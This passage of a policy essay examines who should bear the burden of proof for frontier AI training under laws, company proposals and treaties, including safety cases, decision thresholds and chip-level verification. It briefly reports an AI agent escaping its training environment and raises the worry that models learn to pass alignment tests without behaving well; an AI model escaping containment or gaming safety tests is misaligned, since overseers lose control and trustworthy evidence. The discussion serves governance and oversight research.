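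The statement puts the burden on whoever wants to lift the ban, and "broad scientific consensus" is in effect a standard of proof. The standard is demanding because a sizeable minority of doubtful scientists could keep the ban in place even if most of their colleagues thought a project safe. The statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists. After the Gulf War, by contrast, the Security Council could vote on whether Iraq had met its conditions, though any permanent member could veto the decision. No safety evidence can satisfy the public support condition if voters don't want superintelligence even when it is safe.

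Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending their treaty's restrictions, though they leave the details open. The conditions may include years of solved problems in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreement that the field's methods work, and controls on misuse. An outsider could check the record of solved problems, but that record would come from weaker systems than the one the developers wanted to build.

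The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until lawmakers enacted legislation protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill sets a default outcome but no burden of proof, because a developer could not end the moratorium by itself, even with perfect evidence of safety.

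### Banning traits that could lead to superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan's summary (2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The introduced version is narrower, so a prosecutor would have more to prove.

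The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

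American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so the government would formally bear a heavy burden. But it would only have to prove that a system had one of the traits, not that it was close to being a superintelligence or that anyone meant to build one. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the penalties also apply to reckless violations. The ban is therefore closer to the objective reading of the BWC than to the subjective one.

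Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost the wording of the first trait. Casar has replied to similar worries that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true, but the objection concerns the best current models. To keep those legal, Congress would have to define "automate" much more narrowly.

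The bill puts the burden on companies for training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. Work on such systems would stop immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A company would then have to obtain a charter from the department, submit its plans before development, and get final approval before deploying a model publicly. The European threshold is the same, but crossing it only creates a presumption that the company can rebut.

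The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. *Reason* notes that the current bill uses that term once, without defining it.

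### Safety cases and affirmative safety

In other dangerous industries, a company that needs approval often has to give the regulator a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made oil companies write one for each offshore platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve. The last requires people to trust another AI system first.

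Testing alone supports only modest claims. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's rate of dangerous failure is below *p*, a developer needs about 3/*p* independent trials with no such failure. This is because the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials at a rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which a sceptical regulator would also want proved.

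*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Their evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings, the training process and company practices such as security. A developer that writes a safety case voluntarily has only offered evidence. If affirmative safety were a legal duty, the decision would also go against the developer when the evidence was not good enough.

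The Sanders bill would enact a version of this rule and let the new department set the standard. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The programme could check a company's safety case, but it would be just as useful if the government had to prove the danger itself.

### Anthropic's bill and OpenAI's limits

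A bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. If it failed, the company could go ahead. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate clause on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

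The argument for this arrangement is that it would prevent officials from stopping a useful product, or punishing a company they disliked, on a vague suspicion. The standard may also be less demanding than it looks, because the government would have to prove only a risk of disaster, and a judge might accept a 20 per cent chance of mass deaths as catastrophic. Proving that the risk was "imminent" would be harder. A model that could help someone build a weapon over two years might be very dangerous without being an imminent threat, and a court order might achieve little once the company had released the model. The company would also hold most of the evidence, as the suspected state does in a dispute over a laboratory.

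On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed the opposite allocation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the leading labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits would move over time. A lab would have to stop at each limit until it showed that its safeguards were adequate. This is affirmative safety by agreement among competitors, so its strength would depend on who judged the safeguards and whether a lab could leave the agreement.

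The two proposals differ partly because they serve different purposes. Anthropic's draft covers when a government may use the force of law against a company, which courts usually require the government to justify. OpenAI's is a promise companies would make to one another, and companies can promise more than a legislature might be willing to impose.

### Kaplan's objection to the yardstick

Altman and Brockman need a measure of ability for their limits. They suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

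perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Unlike the European threshold, which counts operations, a perplexity limit would not go out of date as training methods become more efficient. A more efficient method gives a better model for the same number of operations, and the improvement shows up as lower perplexity. Engineers also track a closely related quantity throughout training, so they would know when to stop.

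Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that it is easy to game and that using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

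Kaplan's last point is serious, because a lab could stay just above the perplexity limit while its models became steadily more dangerous. But perplexity could still be one trigger among several. If a lab had to justify itself after crossing any one threshold, whether for computing operations, perplexity or results on tests of dangerous abilities, gaming one measure would be less useful.

### Why these rules don't turn on purpose

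None of these laws and proposals adopts the general purpose criterion, although Scher and colleagues borrow other ideas from arms control. Their challenge inspections follow the CWC, and their fixed limits follow treaties such as the 1974 agreement that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They prefer numerical limits because these prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer words. The phrase "no justification" has led to such disputes.

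A vaccine laboratory's anthrax is dangerous mainly if someone means to use it as a weapon or is careless, but Scher and colleagues think a company with entirely peaceful aims could build a superintelligence that nobody can control. On that view, proof of a good purpose would not be a defence. Purpose would still matter for more familiar dangers, such as a government training a model to design pathogens, and a limit on operations would cover such a project only if it was large enough.

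Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. They therefore use the number of operations as a substitute. A developer that had to justify a training run in advance would face the same problem, because it would also have to predict the model's capabilities.

Purpose matters only through exceptions. The MIRI draft allows medical and other safe uses, but officials would decide in advance which uses qualify, whereas a BWC party can declare its own purpose peaceful. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could therefore argue that these rules don't cover a powerful model it keeps for its own research.

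### Whom the rules bind

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who must show what | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies | Company: its model poses no systemic risk | Extra duties, but sales continue |
| MIRI draft treaty, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | States, which must control their companies | State: the run is acceptable to both inspectors | The run does not start |
| Superintelligence statement | Nobody | Whoever wants to lift the ban: consensus and public support | The ban stays |
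| Sanders bill, listed traits | People and companies | Government: the system has a trait | No conviction |
| Sanders bill, advanced AI | Companies | Company: it meets the department's rules | No approval |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Companies and the US government | Government: an imminent catastrophic risk | The company may go ahead |
| OpenAI's proposal | Labs that agree to it | Lab: adequate safeguards | The lab stops at the limit |

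Only the AI Act is in force among these. It doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would be a poor guide to what one state could demand of another. Governments made a similar exception for their navies in the London Protocol.

National rules also leave companies elsewhere free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar said that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement.

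Only the MIRI draft would make states accountable to one another, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. In September President Trump repeated at the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On 20 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

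## Should states have to justify frontier training in advance?

Copying the BWC's test into an AI agreement would achieve very little, because a ban on models with "no justification" for peaceful purposes would permit almost all frontier training (training models at or near the highest capability or computing power in use). A general-purpose model can write software, translate and help with medical research, so its developer can always name a peaceful use. Only an unusual project would fail the test, such as a large model that a government trained solely to design pathogens.

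The treaty's wording on quantity wouldn't help either. An inspector can compare how much anthrax a laboratory holds with how much its vaccine trials need, but nobody can calculate how much computing power peaceful work needs, because a more capable model is usually better at peaceful work too. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) draws a similar contrast between AI, which has no sharp line between civil and military programmes, and nuclear technology, where a fairly sharp line makes treaties easier to enforce.

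Negotiators would therefore need a stricter test, a different burden of proof, or both. Shifting the burden alone would change little, since a developer could show a peaceful use in a paragraph. To have much effect, the agreement would have to require that training runs be safe enough and specify who bears the burden of proof.

### Showing a purpose and showing safety

To justify a model's purpose, a developer explains who wants the model and what they will do with it. Its evidence would be contracts, budgets and the choice of training data. To justify the model's safety, the developer has to show that its staff can keep the model under control, that thieves cannot copy it, and that its safeguards will stop users from making weapons with it. A developer could justify one without the other. A charity could train a model for drug discovery that also helps an amateur make a nerve agent, and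 an air force could train a target-recognition model that nobody would ever lose control of.

A model's purpose can also change overnight. A state that turns from vaccines to weapons has to grow more anthrax and find a way to spread it, which takes time and leaves traces. But the owner of a medical model can use it to develop weapons without altering it.

Debates about national AI laws involve a similar choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a dispute over whether to regulate the uses of AI or the models. People who favour regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment without burdensome licences. People who favour regulating models would rather put the burden on a few developers than on users. Regulating models is more practical for a treaty, because a state can hope to find another state's large data centres but cannot see what millions of people there ask a model to do.

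### The case for asking first

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wrote in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that if a system could be catastrophically dangerous, its developers must demonstrate that it will be safe before they fully train and deploy it. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) likewise calls for a safety case at the design stage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes developers responsible for safety cases and predicts that they would compete to write thorough ones. They might also compete to write cases that are persuasive without being thorough.

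One reason to put the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their tests, safeguards and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. Before training, though, a developer has evidence only about its plans, its security and how its previous models behaved.

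Some harms are also irreversible. A court could have ordered Uruguay to dismantle its pulp mill, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Harm can also begin before a model goes on sale. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where it was being trained. A rule that applied only at sale would not have covered that incident.

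Clear proof of danger may also come too late to use. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). This is a strong argument because the most convincing evidence that people cannot control a system would be that they had lost control of it. By itself, though, it would also support restricting any new technology, since any of them might have harms that nobody has seen yet. A regulator still needs some reason to think that harm is likely enough to act on, and incidents like the one at OpenAI supply part of that reason.

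*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce the duty gradually. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment or safety case, and eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A run could then go ahead only if the regulator was assured that its risks were low enough. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan such expensive projects carefully.

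That is plausible for notification but much less so for approval, which takes time. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An international agreement would make such delays less of a disadvantage, since competitors would also have to wait for approval.

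### How likely must harm be?

Suppose a regulator must either allow or block a training run, and *p* is the probability that the run would cause serious harm. Let *L* be the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful run, and *B* the benefit lost by wrongly blocking a harmless one. The expected cost of allowing the run is *p* × *L*, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

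*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The same reasoning produced the 5 per cent threshold for dumping waste at sea. The table applies it to two invented training runs. The worst plausible result of run A is a wave of cyberattacks, while run B might end with people losing control of a powerful system.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from allowing a harmful run (*L*) | $60 billion | $20 trillion |
| Benefit lost by blocking a harmless run (*B*) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
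| Block if the probability of harm is above | 25% | 0.1% |
| Evaluators' range for that probability | 10% to 40% | 0% to 2% |
| Expected cost of allowing, at the middle of the range | $15 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected cost of blocking, at the middle of the range | $15 billion | About $20 billion |

The evaluators' range for run A lies on both sides of the 25 per cent line, and in the middle of the range blocking the run costs the same as allowing it. The burden of proof therefore decides the case. The run stops if the developer has to show that the probability is below 25 per cent, and goes ahead if an objector has to show that it is above 25 per cent, because neither can do so. Neither result would be a terrible mistake. Even if the true probability were 22 per cent, blocking the run would cost only $2.4 billion more than allowing it.

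The range for run B also includes its line, so who bears the burden of proof could decide this case too. That choice matters much more here because allowing the run does ten times as much harm as blocking it. This is the best argument for making developers justify runs in advance, but it applies only to runs that could do far more harm than good.

Under the ordinary courtroom standard, an objector would have to prove that harm was more likely than not, and both runs would go ahead. That standard minimises expected cost only when *L* and *B* are equal, because the line is then 50 per cent.

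People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about the numbers that go into it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If wrongly blocking run B cost $2 trillion instead of $20 billion, the line for that run would rise from 0.1 to about 9 per cent. But a blocked developer can usually apply again with better evidence. *B* should then count only the cost of the delay, which may be much smaller, though people would still die waiting for a delayed cure.

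Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is partly why *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The formula can include the chance that a rival would go ahead. If there were a 90 per cent chance that a rival would carry out an equally dangerous run anyway, blocking run A would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, and the line for run A would rise from 25 to about 77 per cent.

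That figure assumes the rival's model would do the same harm without bringing the same benefits. If it brought the benefits too, blocking run A would also sacrifice only a tenth of them, and the line would return to 25 per cent. So the argument is strong when the rival is hostile or careless, but weak when it is an ordinary developer. It is also mainly an argument against a country acting alone, since an agreement that bound the rival would make the rival's run less likely.

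Amodei wants to slow AI development, not stop it, and the legislation he proposes would include risk assessments and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This leaves the burden of proof with the pessimists, because Anthropic would keep working until the evidence convinced it to stop.

### AI as a normal technology

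Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the case for such restrictions is much weaker. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful technology that society can absorb much as it absorbed earlier ones. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

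Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that an intervention needs an especially strong justification. The first is that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, particularly when a less restrictive remedy exists. The second is that it burdens toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools, which can also cut off public access to something useful. The third is that it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

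All three points bear on advance justification, but not equally. A treaty that legislatures had approved would not bypass normal lawmaking. The point about toolmakers applies to misuse, but a developer that loses control of its own system is itself responsible. The formula partly supports the point about precaution, because when the possible loss is modest, as in run A, a small chance of harm is not enough to justify blocking a run.

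Their historical example is encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The American government restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is good evidence that governments can badly underestimate *B*, but weaker evidence about *L*, because nobody feared that encryption software would escape its makers' control.

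Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. They may be too quick to dismiss physical controls, because advanced chips are scarce and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article put the American and Chinese share of the world's computing supply at more than two-thirds. But they are right about cheaper training, which also makes a fixed limit on computing operations go out of date.

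Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient by screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report software flaws, and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves. These measures work no matter who trained the model. They are worth having under any treaty, and they weaken the case for blocking runs whose main danger is misuse, because better defences reduce *L*. They would do less against a system that its own developer could not control, especially one better at attacking than hospitals were at defending. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to licensing and to bans on publishing models.

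### Proving that nothing will go wrong

A common objection is that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons anywhere in the country, and a developer would have to prove that a model would do nothing terrible in any situation. The developer would also have a harder task than a port that wants to dump mud, because the port can test the mud, but there is no model to test before training.

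Some supporters of advance justification answer that they never meant strict proof. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a forum post, argues that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe and that a government body should review it. The post focuses on existing models, but says a full system would probably require evaluation before training too. A reader of *Reframing the burden of proof*, another version of the post, suggested the term "burden of evidence". The reader thought that, in practice, a developer would report how much effort it had spent looking for problems without finding any.

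That is a more reasonable demand, but it leaves open what happens when the search is inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this has already happened at two companies. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level of weapons-related ability that its policy treated as dangerous. But it could not rule out that further testing would find some, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, describing the safeguards as precautionary.

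Both companies thus accepted the burden of showing that their models were below a danger level, and when they could not, the default was extra protection. If the default had been a ban, people would have lost three useful models because of an unresolved doubt. Extra protection at release helps less when the doubt is about whether the developer can control the model during training.

Other facts are easier to establish beforehand because they concern what the developer has done rather than what the model might do. Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay was mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. An inspector could check the security work before training began. According to Constantin, OpenAI would base the first limit on AI ability on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer could at least show that its monitoring works on its current model.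 Good precautions make harm less likely but do not show that the new model will be harmless.

### Secrets and refusals in bad faith

A developer that has to justify a training run may have to reveal how it trains its models. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, since some would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give outside evaluators employee-like access and let them publish their conclusions. The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

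In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. That is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because an agreement meant to slow dangerous development would defeat its own purpose if its safety reports helped laboratories go faster.

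Inspectors can examine secrets that could not be published in a report, but secrecy is a bigger obstacle between states than between a company and a nonprofit. Anthropic chose its evaluators and can end the arrangement. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, Chinese inspectors would examine American training code and American inspectors would examine Chinese code, so each country would have reason to fear that the other's inspectors were also spying. The CWC eased a similar fear with managed access, which works when inspectors know which buildings or chemicals they need to see. In AI training, the code and data that reveal a company's secrets may also be the main evidence of what its model will learn.

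A state with the power to approve its rival's training runs could refuse approval just to hold the rival back. Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar worry about domestic licensing, which they think would give governments lasting power over which models people may release, and more of it as the technology advanced. If two states each needed the other's approval, fear of retaliation would discourage groundless refusals, but less so if one state was comfortably ahead and preferred a complete halt.

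States can still act in bad faith when the burden of proof is on the objector. Russia could not block any laboratory in 2022, but responding to its questions still took the United States and Ukraine months of effort. The work continues during such a dispute, however, whereas a dishonest state could stop it if its approval were required.

### How good is the evidence now?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks much of the discussion about checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has taught the models to behave well or only to pass the tests. She finds the companies'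 safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

Cotra expects the industry to need shared, internationally enforced standards, and wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first. But on her account, no company can yet write a convincing safety case for the most serious risk. If a regulator put the burden of proof on developers today, frontier runs would stop until the science improved, whereas if the burden fell on objectors, the runs would continue, because objectors have no better methods.

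METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate the problem for a narrower question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. That finding would be enough to trigger extra duties if Anthropic had to show that its models were below the threshold, but not if METR had to show that they were above it. METR had seen extensive private data, so more disclosure might not have settled the matter. In a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

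The terms of a review affect how much weight its conclusions deserve. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a foreign government would have little reason to accept a safety case reviewed on those terms. For the two November reviews, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers can at least tell where the gaps are.

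Forecasting a model's abilities before training is harder still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest tasks that models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and that ability is becoming harder to measure. On that trend, a model finished six months after a developer applied for permission could handle tasks about three times as long as the developer's best model could on the day of the application. Tests of the existing model would therefore be a poor guide to the new one, and a regulator would have to judge the application mainly on the developer's precautions.

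## How could an AI agreement divide the burden?

While the evidence about new models stays this uncertain, many disputes over AI training would end in doubt, and an agreement's wording would decide who lost. Suppose, for example, an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would, but allows larger runs for specialised models in weather forecasting and medicine. Country A starts a run of three times the limit in a declared data centre with 1,000 H100 chips. It says the model is for weather and medicine, but Country B suspects it is a general-purpose model.

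At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run passes the limit after about 12 days and finishes after about 35. Country B complains on day 12. A panel of experts hears the dispute and finds the two explanations equally likely.

### One run under three rules

| | Accuser proves a breach | Burden shifts after a prima facie case | State justifies the run in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks first | Country B | Country B | Country A, before training |
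| Evidence due | B: the size of the run and its forbidden purpose | B: the size of the run. A: code, data and contracts | A: code, data and expected operations |
| Who decides | The panel, after a complaint | The panel, after A's answer | The panel, before training |
| The run meanwhile | Continues | Continues if A answers on time | Does not start |
| If the panel is evenly divided | A wins | Depends on which burden shifted | The run does not start |

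If the accuser bears the burden of proof, Country B can establish the size of the run by calculation, because Country A has declared the data centre. It can't establish the purpose without seeing the training data. It might know that Country A has hired engineers who build chatbots, but a medical model that answers doctors' questions would need the same engineers. Even if Country B wins, the ruling might come after day 35. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

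If the burden shifts, Country B only has to show the size of the run. This rule would burden too many innocent anthrax laboratories, but it would affect few AI projects, because few need 1,000 chips for a month. The agreement has to specify which burden shifts, which the wool shirts ruling left ambiguous. If the panel is evenly divided, Country B loses if only the burden of production has shifted, while Country A loses if the whole burden of proof has.

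If runs must be justified in advance and Country A starts one without approval, Country B has to prove only that the run was too large and that nobody had approved it. But honest projects have to wait for approval. A related version of the draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, covers smaller runs and counts 30 days without a reply as approval, though the agency can keep extending the period. A similar wait would nearly double the time Country A needed for its model.

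Scher and colleagues add a presumption about purpose. Under Article II of their draft, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Country B would therefore not have to prove purpose, the hardest part of its case. But Article XII lets states take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort. Under the presumption, though, even an unauthorised weather model that broke the limits would meet the condition about aim. Negotiators could limit the presumption to lesser steps, such as stopping the run, and require actual evidence of purpose before anyone used force. However, this would give a state determined to build superintelligence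 more time.

### Which evidence could meet which duty

Country B's simplest duty is to show how large the run was. Under the draft treaty, each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, with the location, type and number of its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to build unique identifiers into chips and record them in an international registry. A register shows the most that 1,000 chips could have done, but it doesn't show what they did, and Country A's whole run could fit between two updates. Inspectors can count the chips and check that they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. None of these measures shows what the run was for,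 because a weather model and a chatbot can use the same chips.

Sensors can show what kind of work the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested only whether a chip was training, using the chips' own readings of power, temperature and memory use, and reached 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip.

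Readings like these could expose a false cover story. If Country A had said its chips were running a conventional weather simulation, which calculates the movement of air from physical equations, the readings would show that this was false. But Country A says it is training a weather model, and the readings don't show what data it is using or for what purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers the distinction between training and inference too coarse for checking most of the rules it studied.

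If Country A has to account for its chips, it needs records of what they ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple log of projects and their sizes weak, because an operator could probably falsify it. Inspectors can check a detailed record by re-running parts of the work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work, so most of the proposals would establish the size of a run better than its contents.

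*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for all traffic in and out of a data centre. If Country A could later show that its declared work matched the hashes, Country B could be confident that nothing else had run there. The paper does not address which work an agreement should allow. A match would therefore prove that Country A had described its work accurately, but not that the work was permitted.

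Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested another check on an operator's account. The method records the electrical pattern of declared work on a chip and flags anything different. On one chip, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It depends on the operator running only declared work during the first recording, since training during that recording can make the monitor miss later training. The declared work was inference and idling, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could tell training a weather model from training a chatbot.

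Code and data come closest to showing purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors check both against the agreement's restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip, could let a developer prove that it used or avoided particular datasets without revealing them. Country A might prove that it used atmospheric measurements and medical scans but no general web text. That would be good evidence of a weather model's purpose. A medical model that reads patients' notes also has to learn ordinary language, so the same proof would be harder to give. In either case, the training data cannot show how the owner will use the finished model or whether the owner will train it further.

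Evidence about intentions has to come from people or their private messages. Three of the six methods Baker and colleagues recommend are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start using them with little preparation, but a whistleblower programme works only if someone knows the truth and is willing to tell it.

Evidence from the declared data centre can't show that Country A has no second run elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking an AI agreement. An agreement could require the holder to account for its declared sites and leave the accuser to find hidden ones. Each side would then need only evidence it can plausibly get, but a country with a well-hidden site would be presumed to comply.

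### Writing the permitted purpose

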